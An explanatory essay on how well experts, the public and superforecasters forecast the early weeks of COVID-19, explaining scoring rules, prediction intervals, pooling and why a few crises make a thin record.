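# How well forecasters did in the first weeks of unprecedented crises

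## What an early forecast is and how it is scored

On 28 January 2020, when 2,798 cases of a new coronavirus had been confirmed worldwide, the forecasting website Good Judgment Open asked the public how many cases the World Health Organization (WHO) would have counted by 20 March (*How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported*, 2020). The total was more than 200,000.

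An early forecast is a dated, checkable statement about a crisis, made within about eight weeks of its public recognition. Epidemiologists, economists, security analysts and hobbyists publish such forecasts within days, when almost nobody knows much, and governments and firms act on some of them. "This may get very bad" is not checkable, because no outcome could make it false. The January 2020 question was checkable because it had resolution criteria, the written rules that settle a forecasting question, which in this case relied on the figure in WHO's own data for the day. Good Judgment Open is a forecasting platform, a website where many people record probabilities on such questions and later receive scores. Tournament organisers have used scores like these to pick out superforecasters, people with top accuracy in earlier tournaments.

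When people complain that the experts got a crisis wrong, they may mean that nobody foresaw it, that forecasters misjudged its course once it had begun, or that forecasters gave a range too narrow for what they knew. For example, two people might each have guessed on 28 January 2020 that WHO would count 40,000 COVID-19 cases by 20 March. The first gave a 90% prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome nine times in ten, of 20,000 to 80,000. The second gave one of 5,000 to 1 million. Both guesses were too low by a factor of five, but only the first person claimed knowledge that nobody had. Early forecasts are evidence about misjudged courses and narrow ranges, but almost no evidence about foresight, because people make them after the crisis has become public.

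### Forecasts, scenarios and warnings

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, all things considered. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, call it an unconditional prediction, so its range must be wide enough to include the forecaster's uncertainty about government policy and public behaviour. A scenario projection describes what would happen if certain conditions held, usually with no estimate of how likely those conditions are. Runge and colleagues point out that modellers can turn scenario projections into a forecast if they choose scenarios that span the real uncertainty, assign a probability to each, and combine the projections using those probabilities as weights.

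A scenario is easy to mistake for a forecast. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran an exercise about a fictional coronavirus pandemic that killed 65 million people. Three months later people were asking whether the exercise had predicted the outbreak in China. The centre replied in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that it had made no prediction and that the imaginary virus did not resemble the real one.

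Researchers cannot score a scenario just by comparing it with what happened, because the conditions it assumed may not have occurred. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split the gap between a projection and the observed figure into the model's error and the difference between the assumed world and the real one. Suppose a model projects 10,000 hospital admissions if few people take a vaccine, but many people take it and 8,000 admissions follow. The projection looks 2,000 too high. But if low uptake would really have led to 12,000 admissions, the model was 2,000 too low, and the difference in uptake added 4,000 in the other direction. Nobody can observe the 12,000, so it has to be estimated, for instance from places where uptake was low.

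A warning is a statement about what could happen, made to someone who can act on it. In *The Warning Renaissance*, Johnathan Proctor (2024) argues that warnings from US intelligence agencies should be explicit, persuade decision-makers and prompt an informed decision, and describes the mindset behind them as favouring "possibilities over probabilities". It may have been right to warn of a bank run that never comes. If a warning includes a probability, that probability is a forecast, and one can score it like any other.

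### Base rates and degrees of precedent

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The past cases used to calculate it are the reference class. A chapter of teaching notes, *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), estimates the chance, as of November 2021, that Joe Biden would still be US president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 (84%) had run their full length. Biden had already served 288 days, and leaving out the terms that ended sooner than that gives 49 of 53 (92%). Death rates for a man of 78 give about 85%.

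Those classes roughly agree, and Biden did serve out the term. The notes also describe an article on the 2016 election that put Donald Trump in a class of media-friendly candidates who "could never be president", noted that no such candidate had ever won, and gave him a 3% chance after allowing for the polls. That choice of class determined the answer in advance. The notes recommend using the simplest class available or averaging over many.

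A crisis is unprecedented if forecasters had no set of closely similar past cases, though this is always a matter of degree. COVID-19 was preceded by influenza pandemics and by SARS, the 2002–03 outbreak of a related coronavirus. SARS was the readiest comparison. Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), which opened on 21 February, noted in its introduction that the new disease had already killed more people than SARS. The two kinds of precedent supported opposite forecasts, because health authorities stopped SARS after about 8,000 cases, while every influenza pandemic had spread worldwide. The 2008 financial crisis was likewise preceded by the 1930s and many foreign banking crises, and forecasters had to decide whether the United States of the 2000s was comparable. A first-of-kind AI incident, a harmful event that AI helps cause in a way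 nobody has seen before, is among the least precedented cases, and forecasters may have no base rate to start from.

### How the scores work

A score compares a forecast with what happened. Useful scores are proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Improper scores are easy to invent. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the help page of another forecasting platform, gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster put on the correct outcome. Someone who thinks a fair die has a 17% chance of showing a six would average 0.72 by forecasting 17% and 0.80 by forecasting 5%, so the score rewards overconfidence.

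The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and closer to zero is better. If one person gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 40%, and it happens, their Brier scores are (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and their log scores are −2.30 and −0.92.

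| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

(Some platforms add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every Brier figure.)

The Brier and log scores differ most for forecasters who were nearly certain and wrong. If the event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% have nearly the same Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.998, but log scores of −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of 0% has a log score of minus infinity. This difference matters a good deal for unprecedented crises, because the log score most heavily penalizes forecasters who ruled out what then happened.

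Neither number is very informative for a single event. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and it can be judged only over many events. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated person puts at 10% should occur. If the true chance in the example was 10%, the person who said 10% had the better expected Brier score, 0.09 against 0.18, but would still score worse than the other one time in ten.

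For quantities such as next week's deaths, forecasters give ranges, called prediction intervals. The simplest check is coverage, the share of intervals that contained the outcome. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, computes it across locations on a given date. With 90% intervals for the 50 US states, about 45 should contain the true figure; if only 25 do, coverage is 50% and the intervals were far too narrow. A surprise tends to hit many states at once, so they amount to far fewer than 50 independent tests. Coverage also ignores width, so a forecaster can score exactly 90% by giving uselessly wide ranges nine times out of ten and a range that is sure to miss the tenth time.

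The weighted interval score, which *EpiFlow* calls the de facto standard among epidemic forecasters, penalizes both wide intervals and intervals that miss the outcome, so lower scores are better. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) set it out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a US collection of forecasts from many teams. Each interval's penalty is its width. If the outcome falls outside the interval, the formula adds the distance missed times 2/α, where α is the probability left outside the interval, 0.1 for a 90% interval. For example, if a forecast has a median of 200 deaths and a 90% interval of 100 to 300, and the outcome is 400, the interval's penalty is 200 + 20 × 100 = 2,200. The formula multiplies this by α/2, giving 110, adds half the median's error, 100, and divides by 1.5 (the number of intervals plus a half), for a score of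 140. An interval of 50 to 450 around the same median would have scored 80. Had the outcome been 200, the narrow interval would have scored better, with 6.7 against 13.3. The Hub asked for eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%, whose weighted penalties are added in the same way.

Different proper scores can rank forecasters differently, mostly when all the forecasts were badly wrong. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of the hospital beds needed on a certain day, one centred on 60 and fairly spread out, the other centred on 80 and tighter. The actual number is 190. The log score slightly favours the forecast centred on 60 (−9.37 against −9.69), because its longer tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The weighted interval score favours the one centred on 80 (87.8 against 103.9), because it was nearer. A hospital planning for the 95th percentile would have prepared 118 beds under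 the first forecast and 128 under the second. Bracher and colleagues prefer the weighted interval score for COVID-19, but say the log score suits cases where one misguided forecast has severe consequences.

A linear pool is an average of several people's probability distributions, with equal weights unless stated. Pooling 10% and 40% gives 25%, which has a Brier score of 0.56 if the event happens, slightly better than the two people's average score of 0.585. With ranges, the pool averages the probabilities, not the endpoints. If one expert is sure of 10,000 to 20,000 cases and another of 100,000 to 200,000, the pooled forecast includes both ranges and is therefore wide. This width is often an advantage. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an evaluation of six-month COVID-19 projections, found a linear pool of models consistently more reliable than any single model in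 the periods before a new variant invalidated their assumptions.

Last, a baseline model is a simple forecast, such as "next week will be like this week", that other forecasts are compared with. If a forecaster's weighted interval score is 80 and the baseline's is 100, the forecaster's error is a fifth smaller. *EpiFlow* uses a standard statistical extrapolation of past figures as its baseline, while Metaculus uses pure chance, which gives every answer the same probability. The January 2020 question had five answer ranges, so chance gave each one 20%, and anyone who gave the top range less than that did worse than chance.

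### The limits of a record built on few crises

Scores become informative when averaged over many events, and unprecedented crises are few. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of disaster on five independent occasions. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so one apparent miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Scoring a thousand people's forecasts of COVID-19 does not solve the problem, because they all faced the same pandemic and could all make the same mistake.

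The cases that people remember are also a biased selection. After 2008 the press paid a lot of attention to economists who had predicted the crash. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why such credit misleads, using a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. It compares an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to the ideal forecast. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 to 1.35. Even calibrated forecasts look too low when people select the cases that turned out most extreme, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) also argues. A list of outbreaks that became pandemics will therefore include many early forecasts that were too low, almost regardless of the forecasters' skill, while few people reread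 the forecasts for outbreaks that fizzled. A study of forecasting skill needs outbreaks that receded within months, such as mpox in 2022, as much as it needs COVID-19.

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that public economic forecasts can negate themselves, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) returns to that argument. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, point to the Imperial College projections of March 2020, which put deaths in the millions without social distancing. Britain and the United States then acted, and the epidemic no longer followed the projections. In Record and Pershing's own simulations, a population that responded quickly enough to a forecast of the epidemic's peak lowered that peak by about 12%, and an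 overly pessimistic forecast could lower it further. When a high forecast is followed by a low outcome, the forecast may therefore have been wrong, or it may have prompted the response that lowered the outcome.

In some cases no forecast can be correct, because people's response to it changes the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine policymakers who impose distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50%, and distancing that always works. Any forecast above 50% then leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many. If people responded gradually, so that the chance of many infections were one minus the forecast, a forecast of 50% would be correct. Boeken and colleagues propose making separate forecasts for what happens with distancing and without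 it. But they prove that the usual proper scores then no longer reliably reward the correct answer, since the forecasts affect whether distancing is imposed.

Early in an epidemic, limited testing makes even the present uncertain. Modellers call a probability distribution over the current state a nowcast, which *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, distinguishes from a forecast. Counting rules also change. On 17 February 2020 Good Judgment Open had to amend its January question because WHO had begun to report clinically diagnosed cases alongside laboratory-confirmed ones. A month later WHO moved the cut-off time for its daily figures, and WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 18 March cautioned that new cases might not equal the difference between consecutive daily totals. The next day's report, published one day before the question's deadline,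 put the total above 200,000. WHO noted that the first 100,000 cases had taken over three months and the next 100,000 only 12 days. At that speed, a forecaster who predicted the growth rate correctly but was a few days off on timing, or who predicted infections correctly while laboratories fell behind, could still choose the wrong answer range.

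## Surveys of experts as COVID-19 spread

In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) report thirteen weekly surveys of a panel of infectious-disease modellers, conducted from 18 February to 11 May 2020. They asked the panel for numerical predictions about the US epidemic and sent the pooled answers to state and federal health agencies. When the surveys began, nobody had published a large computational model of the US epidemic. Only the first six surveys produced early forecasts, made by 26 March, within eight weeks of WHO declaring an international emergency on 30 January. The other seven are useful mainly for comparison.

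### How the surveys worked

McAndrew and Reich defined an expert as a researcher who had spent a substantial part of their career designing, building or interpreting models of infectious disease. They approached 72 people by email and through a Slack channel for COVID-19 modellers. Forty-one took part in at least one survey, and 15 to 22 answered each week (18.6 on average). Each survey opened on a Monday and closed the next day. From 9 March, the experts received feedback on their earlier forecasts.

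The surveys included 73 questions, 48 of which had outcomes that could later be checked. They regularly asked how many cases the United States would have confirmed by the coming Sunday. Other questions were about deaths by the end of the year or the share of infections that tests had found. Even choosing the questions was hard. McAndrew's slides, *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19*, show that the first survey asked whether the United States would have more than 100 confirmed cases on 1 April. By 29 March it had about 140,000.

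In the first eight surveys, the experts gave the smallest possible, most likely and largest possible number of cases. McAndrew and Reich turned each expert's three numbers into a triangular probability distribution, which rises in a straight line from the smallest value to the most likely, then falls in a straight line to the largest. For an expert who answered 10, 30 and 50, this gives a one in eight chance of fewer than 20 cases and no chance of more than 50. McAndrew and Reich then averaged the distributions with equal weights to make a linear pool.

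In April, McAndrew and Reich changed the format to make their questions clearer. Experts now assigned probabilities to preset ranges of case numbers and gave percentiles for deaths. In the earlier format, "largest possible" could mean a hard ceiling or the top of a reasonable range, but in the triangular distribution it was always a ceiling.

### Cases a week ahead

In the first four surveys, the pooled median for the coming Sunday's case count was on average 51% too low. In the other nine, it was off by an average of 2.5%, but this figure makes the panel look more accurate than it was because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average. For example, in survey 5, on 16–17 March, the experts expected reported cases to triple in a week, according to a copy of the survey's summary posted on a forum as *expert opinions*. That would have meant about 11,000 cases on 22 March, but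 33,404 were reported.

Some of the later improvement also came from the experts predicting a running total. On 20 April the total was already 751,062. If 200,000 more cases had followed and an expert had expected only half of them, the forecast would have been about 11% too low. In mid-March, nine-tenths of the next Sunday's total had yet to be counted, so expecting half of the new cases would have made the forecast 45% too low. McAndrew and Reich note that accuracy improved once the experts began to get feedback. The feedback may well have helped, but the epidemic's growth was slowing at the same time, and the surveys cannot separate the two effects.

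All thirteen of the pool's 90% intervals contained the outcome. McAndrew and Reich take this as a sign that the intervals were perhaps too wide, but it is weak evidence. If the intervals were perfectly calibrated and the weeks independent, the chance of thirteen hits in thirteen would be 0.9¹³, or about 25%. For intervals wide enough to contain 99% of outcomes, the chance would be 88%, so the record favours "too wide" over "just right" by a factor of only 3.5. It is better evidence against serious overconfidence, since intervals that contained 70% of outcomes would have only about a 1% chance of thirteen hits. But the weeks were not independent, so this evidence is weaker than the arithmetic suggests.

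At least one of the hits was also close to a miss. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, went back to the summaries that McAndrew and Reich published at the time. The pool's 80% interval for 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180, well below the outcome of 33,404. If its 90% interval did contain the outcome, the outcome fell between the pool's 90th and 95th percentiles.

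### The March sample

The best-known result from these surveys makes the experts look much worse. On 30 March 2020 Katy Milkman, a professor at the Wharton business school, tweeted that few experts' intervals had included the actual number of US infections only two weeks ahead (reproduced in Hot Air, 2020). According to a forecasting hobbyist's post, *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts versus Metaculus forecasts*, 18 experts gave an average estimate of 20,000 cases, and the actual figure was 122,653. Only three of the 18 had an 80% range that included it.

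These were McAndrew and Reich's experts. Milkman's figures came from the news site FiveThirtyEight, and *COVID19 expert survey* (McAndrew and Reich, 2020), the online archive of the series, lists FiveThirtyEight's coverage under survey 5. Recchia and colleagues also trace the figures to that survey, which 18 modellers completed on 16–17 March. So the panel with thirteen hits out of thirteen also produced the notorious miss. The two records don't conflict, because the hits were all forecasts for the coming Sunday and the miss was for the Sunday after, 29 March.

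The popular version needs two corrections, both of which make the error larger. The figure of 122,653 was a preliminary weekend count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Mishra, reporting for Reuters, gave the CDC's tally as of 29 March as 140,904, and McAndrew and Reich's database has 139,061, so the average estimate was too low by a factor of about seven. The 18 modellers also gave the smallest and largest possible values rather than 80% ranges, and only the pool had an 80% interval, of 10,500 to 81,500. Fifteen of them had therefore named a "largest possible" number that the true count passed within two weeks. For a modeller who meant that number as a ceiling, this is a worse failure than missing with an 80% range.

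The experts had little information on 16 March. The latest CDC count, reported by The Jerusalem Post that day, was 3,536 cases, more than double the count published on 13 March. An estimate of 20,000 implied that cases would rise nearly sixfold in two weeks, but they rose almost fortyfold.

The hobbyists first claimed in their post that, if all 18 people were well calibrated, about 14 of their ranges should have included the outcome. A reader, Daniel Filan, pointed out the mistake. If 18 people each give a centred 80% range for the same roll of a 100-sided die, they should all write 10 to 90, and about one time in five the roll will land outside every range. A miss by nearly everyone is therefore weak evidence that the experts were overconfident.

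The evidence of overconfidence therefore has to come from more than one question, and some of it comes from the forecasts of case counts. McAndrew and Reich compared the experts with an "unskilled forecaster" who spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest values that anyone on the panel had named. In each of the first five surveys, the typical expert scored worse than this very crude forecast because they had put too little probability, sometimes none, on high counts.

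Growth in testing partly explains why the experts' March estimates were too low. Hot Air noted that US laboratories were running perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 tests a day when the experts answered, and about 100,000 a day by 29 March. An expert could have been right about the spread of the virus and still guessed too few confirmed cases. The experts' ranges were still too narrow, because anyone unsure how fast testing would grow should have given a higher upper limit. A week later, on 23–24 March, the panel's pooled estimate for 29 March had improved to 117,000 cases, about 16% too low.

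### How overconfident people can form a cautious pool

A linear pool's variance is the average of its members' variances plus the variance of their means, so members who disagree make the pool wide even if each of them is sure. Suppose five forecasters each spread their probability evenly over a narrow range:

- 5,000 to 10,000 cases
- 10,000 to 20,000
- 20,000 to 30,000
- 30,000 to 50,000
- 100,000 to 200,000

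The outcome is 120,000, which is outside four of the five ranges. But the pooled forecast puts a fifth of its probability on each range, and its 90% interval, from 6,250 to 175,000, contains the outcome.

A pooled interval can capture a high outcome if just one or two members forecast even higher numbers. Each of the 18 equally weighted members supplies 5.6% of the pool's probability. If one person's whole distribution lies above the outcome, the outcome cannot be above the pool's 95th percentile, so the 90% interval will not be too low. The same is true of the 80% interval if there are two such people. The thirteen hits may therefore have depended, in the worst weeks, on one or two pessimists. Pooling does not help when too few people forecast high enough numbers. Only three of the 18 gave ranges that reached the true count for 29 March, and the pool's 80% interval missed by a wide margin.

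The pool was also the safest forecast to rely on. It was seldom the best, but it ranked in the top half of the panel on 36 of 44 questions, and its average rank, at the 73rd percentile, was better than that of any expert who had completed ten or more surveys. McAndrew and Reich tried giving more weight to experts with better scores, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy, because experts who did well one week often didn't do well the next.

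### Deaths by the end of the year

The pool did better on deaths, although the outcome was nine months away. McAndrew and Reich asked five times between 16 March and 4 May how many people in the United States would die of COVID-19 by the end of 2020. The country had counted 68 deaths when they first asked. All five pooled medians were too low, ranging from 150,000 to somewhat over 250,000, compared with the 336,802 deaths reported by the COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer group that compiled state figures. But the pooled probability of more than 250,000 deaths was 45% on 16 March and 46% on 30 March. Each of those forecasts has a Brier score of about 0.30, compared with 0.81 for a forecast of 10%.

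For comparison, Recchia and colleagues note that on 31 March scientists in the US administration announced an estimate whose upper end was 240,000.

All five intervals for deaths contained the outcome, but this counts as only one test because the outcome was the same each time. The intervals were also extremely wide. The 90% interval on 16 March ran from 6,000 to over a million deaths, or from fewer deaths than a mild flu season causes to the worst epidemic in American history. A hospital planner could have done little with it. The chance of deaths passing a given threshold, such as 250,000, was more useful, and anyone could calculate it from the same pooled forecast.

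The range was wide mostly because the experts disagreed with each other. Business Insider's *More than a dozen researchers predicted how the US's coronavirus outbreak will end*, a report from that month, describes individual forecasts that ran from thousands of deaths to 1 million. With forecasts that far apart, some of the 18 experts must have been badly wrong, but nobody could tell which ones.

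### Infections that nobody had counted

From 2 March to 27 April the experts also estimated how many infections testing was missing. Their pooled medians implied that laboratories had confirmed between 6% and 16% of all US infections. Computer models from the same weeks produced similar estimates, and the agreement looked reassuring.

Early in 2021, modellers estimated the same quantity again with much more data. Three of the four retrospective estimates that McAndrew and Reich found were far higher than the experts' figures. For early March 2020 they were 100 to 1,000 times higher, and the share of infections detected may have been as low as 0.1%. By late April the two sets of estimates were much closer. The experts and the models had agreed in March, but this was poor evidence that either was right, because both were based on the same scanty test results. McAndrew and Reich also suggest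 that the experts may have relied on the models.

This error probably contributed to the inaccurate forecasts of confirmed cases. If many infections are undetected, a rapid expansion of testing will find a lot of them at once.

### Forecasts under two policies

In each of the last three surveys, the panel forecast case numbers for one US state under two policies. On 4 May, for example, the pooled forecast for Texas in mid-June was 1,358 cases a day if the state kept loosening restrictions and 825 if it did not. Texas reopened its shops, and the forecast for loosening was off by 23%, while the other was off by 54%. McAndrew and Reich found the same pattern in Georgia and Washington. The forecasts for the policy they judged closer to what happened were off by 18% in Georgia and 5% in Washington, and the forecasts for the alternative were off by about 75% in both states.

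These results look good, but they came three months into the crisis and test only half of what the experts said. Nobody saw what would have happened in Texas without reopening, and Howerton and Lessler describe this problem for all such projections. It is even debatable which policy Georgia followed. McAndrew and Reich compared events there with the forecast for no loosening because the state extended its stay-at-home order, but the extension was for people at high risk.

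### Experts and the public in Britain

McAndrew and Reich surveyed only experts, but in April 2020 Recchia and colleagues put four questions to 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public. Nearly everyone answered between 7 and 12 April, about ten weeks after WHO's declaration, so these forecasts fall slightly outside the early window. Each person gave a best guess and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth.

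Recchia and colleagues defined "expert" more loosely. They recruited through social media and accepted epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, virologists and clinicians, the kinds of people journalists were asking for predictions. The sample included 65 statisticians but only 19 epidemiologists and one virologist.

| Question (to 31 December 2020) | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges that held it | Public's ranges that held it |
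|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, world | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

Experts and the public both underestimated deaths and infections, but experts came closer. The difference was modest for deaths and very large for infections, where the typical member of the public was off by a factor of 25 and the typical expert by a factor of three. The public guessed far too high on fatality rates. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the experts had simply seen early estimates of the fatality rate.

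Both groups gave ranges that were far too narrow. A calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four outcomes on average, but the experts' ranges contained 1.8 and the public's 0.5. The quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test did only slightly better, at 0.7.

Filan's objection about the die applies to each of these questions taken alone, and four related questions are not many. Only the count of UK deaths was a recorded figure. The other three outcomes all depend on fatality rates that an Imperial College team estimated in October 2020, so an error in those rates would change three rows of the table. Recchia and colleagues also asked for the best guess before the range, an order known to make people's ranges narrower. Even so, the experts' ranges failed on all four questions, including the one about UK deaths, and in the same direction as the American modellers'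 ranges three weeks earlier. It seems safe to conclude that individual experts were overconfident in the spring of 2020, and that most other people were more so.

Other surveys from the time also found that the public underestimated the pandemic. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, found that both health workers and other people underestimated its scale and duration, though health workers did so somewhat less. Recchia and colleagues describe a German survey from mid-March in which deaths passed the median forecast for the end of the year after 16 days. People also often underestimate fast growth in laboratory experiments.

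### Panels and question wording

A survey needs no model and almost no data, so researchers can start one in the first week of a crisis and ask questions that models were not built to answer. In mid-March, McAndrew and Reich's panel put the chance of a second wave between August and December at 73%, and cases surged that autumn. McAndrew and Reich dated and published every answer, so anyone can check its accuracy. Asking the same question each week also shows how opinion changed.

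The panels, however, were small and self-selected. Thirty-one of the 72 people McAndrew and Reich approached never took part, and different people answered in different weeks, so a change in the pooled forecast could reflect changed opinions or a different set of respondents. Recchia and colleagues add that the experts who advise governments or appear on television may differ from those who fill in surveys. They cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others in which experts the media consulted more often were more overconfident.

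The surveys are harder to compare because the question format changed in April. The pooled forecast beat the typical expert by the most when experts gave a smallest, most likely and largest value, and by much less once they assigned probabilities to ranges. Some of the individual overconfidence in March may therefore have come from the question format. Experts asked for three numbers can forget about values above their largest, which they would see listed if they had to fill in a set of ranges.

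The wording could also have influenced the answers. McAndrew's slides show that the question about deaths in 2020 opened with a reminder that seasonal flu had killed between 11,000 and 95,000 Americans a year over the previous nine seasons. In effect, this gave the experts a low reference class. Most of their estimates were well above that range, but nobody tested how they would have answered if the question had mentioned the 1918 pandemic instead.

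## Forecasting platforms in early 2020

People had been recording probabilities about the new virus on forecasting platforms for a month when McAndrew and Reich opened their first survey on 18 February 2020. Metaculus opened a question on 19 January. Good Judgment Open followed on 28 January with its question about WHO's case count, which it ran for the television programme Fareed Zakaria GPS and a private forecasting workshop.

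Good Judgment Open offered five answers for WHO's case count on 20 March: fewer than 10,000, 10,000 to 25,000, 25,000 to 100,000, 100,000 to 200,000, and more than 200,000. On this question, 831 forecasters made 3,268 forecasts, while the site's older questions averaged 160 forecasters and 474 forecasts. The question settled on 19 March, a day early, when WHO's total passed 200,000. The crowd's final forecast was 100% for the right answer, but by then WHO had already published the total.

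### How the probabilities moved

The forecast that made this question famous came from a team of superforecasters paid by Good Judgment, the company behind the site, who answered separately from those 831 people. On 20 February they gave "more than 200,000" a probability of 3%, according to both *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, a Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, and *It's the ignorance, stupid*, a note from Cambridge's Winton Centre, which studies how to communicate risk.

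*'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020), a Time article from that June, makes the same team look much better. Law credits the team with predicting in early February that the count would be between 100,000 and 200,000, and adds that the world reached 200,000 one day before the deadline. Law describes this as a success, but the team had confidently forecast the wrong range. The two accounts are compatible, because the dated record suggests that the team put nearly all its probability on that range and 3% on the range above it. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a weekly bulletin from a political-risk consultancy, put the superforecasters at 86% for 100,000 to 200,000 on 13 March, down from a peak of 96% in early March.

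| Forecast | 100,000 to 200,000 | More than 200,000 (the outcome) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | at most 97% | 3% | −3.5 |
| Early March | 96% | at most 4% | −3.2 at best |
| 13 March | 86% | 13% | −2.0 |
| Even split over five ranges | 20% | 20% | −1.6 |

Even a week before the deadline, the superforecasters did worse than an even split of probability over all five answers. That comparison is lenient, because the count had passed 25,000 by 20 February, which ruled out the two lowest answers. An even split over the other three would have scored −1.1.

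A single miss is weak evidence of overconfidence. But the team had a month to correct the forecast, and the Winton Centre notes that after two weeks the team had seen no reason to change it.

### What the forecasters were extrapolating

Forecasters probably arrived at the 3% by comparing the growth required with recent case counts. Tamay's Metaculus question *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus will be reported* (2020) settled at 71,810 cases worldwide on 17 February. The total would have had to rise by about 4,000 cases a day for 32 days to pass 200,000 by 20 March. China alone had reported 3,887 new cases in a day in early February, but its daily numbers were by then falling. Passing 200,000 therefore seemed to require a month of daily counts as high as those at the worst of the Chinese outbreak. The rules for counting cases had also just changed, and Petropoulos and Makridakis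 (2020), in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, warned that such changes make forecasts less accurate and more uncertain.

The mistake was to treat the total as one trend. It combined a large count in China that had nearly stopped growing with a small count elsewhere that was doubling every few days, and for several weeks the slowdown in China hid the growth elsewhere. Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus outside of China* (2020) settled at 9,170 on 2 March. China's count had levelled off at about 80,000, so for the total to pass 200,000, cases elsewhere had to reach about 120,000, or thirteen times as many, within 18 days. That required them to double slightly faster than every five days. Doubling every six days would have produced a total of about 153,000, and doubling every four days about 287,000. Someone unsure whether the doubling time was four days or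 six should have given similar probabilities to the top two answers, which were divided at 200,000, but the superforecasters gave 96% to the lower one.

Large outbreaks in Italy, Iran and South Korea, and then a rapid expansion of testing, changed the outlook. So did WHO's description of the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March. Eurasia Group reported that the probability of the top range then "surged" to 13%. That jump is a little odd, because the announcement gave forecasters almost no new data. By 27 March, WHO (2020) had counted 509,164 cases, 286,697 of them in Europe. The Western Pacific region, which includes China, accounted for only 960 of that day's 46,484 new cases.

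Even on 13 March the published reasoning assumed linear growth. Eurasia Group noted that the total had reached 125,288, up by about 7,000 in a day after a rise of 5,000 the day before, and estimated that "at this rate" it would be around 190,000 on 20 March. Eight more days at 7,000 would give about 181,000. But the daily rise was itself growing, and if it had kept growing by just 7% a day, the total would have passed 200,000 by the deadline. Eurasia Group acknowledged that faster growth could easily take the count past 200,000, which makes the 13% forecast hard to defend.

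The superforecasters were also slow on the economy. Eurasia Group reported that they gave the euro area a 78% chance in early February, and still 51% on 6 March, of having no quarter of negative growth through the end of 2020. Its economy shrank in both of the next two quarters reported. Good Judgment's *Will coronavirus cause a US recession in 2020* records that the superforecasters raised their probability of a US recession from 18% in January to 36% in March, and the recession had begun by then. These misses concerned the same pandemic, so they should not count as independent evidence against the forecasters.

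### Deaths, reopening and vaccines

On 17 March, four days after the 13 March bulletin, the same group of superforecasters made one of the best early forecasts of the pandemic. The United States had reported fewer than 100 deaths by then, and the midpoint of their forecasts for deaths worldwide by 31 March 2021 was about 2.5 million. The official count on that date was 2,818,245, so the midpoint was 11% too low. In the same week, McAndrew and Reich's panel forecast US deaths over nine months, and its median was much further off.

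This figure comes from Krueger, who profiled the company for the Pennsylvania Gazette, an alumni magazine, and who quotes a senior adviser to Good Judgment on its importance. She gives the midpoint but no range, so readers cannot tell how sure the forecasters were. A single accurate midpoint can also result partly from errors that cancel out. The same team, for example, was too pessimistic about vaccines. Bloomberg Businessweek's *'Superforecasters' Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (27 May 2020) reported that they saw a 9% chance of a widely available vaccine before April 2021. US regulators authorised the first vaccines in December, and Americans had received more than 100 million doses by the end of March. The superforecasters did revise this forecast, and Krueger notes that the European Central Bank cited their growing confidence, over the summer of 2020, in a vaccine by early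 2021.

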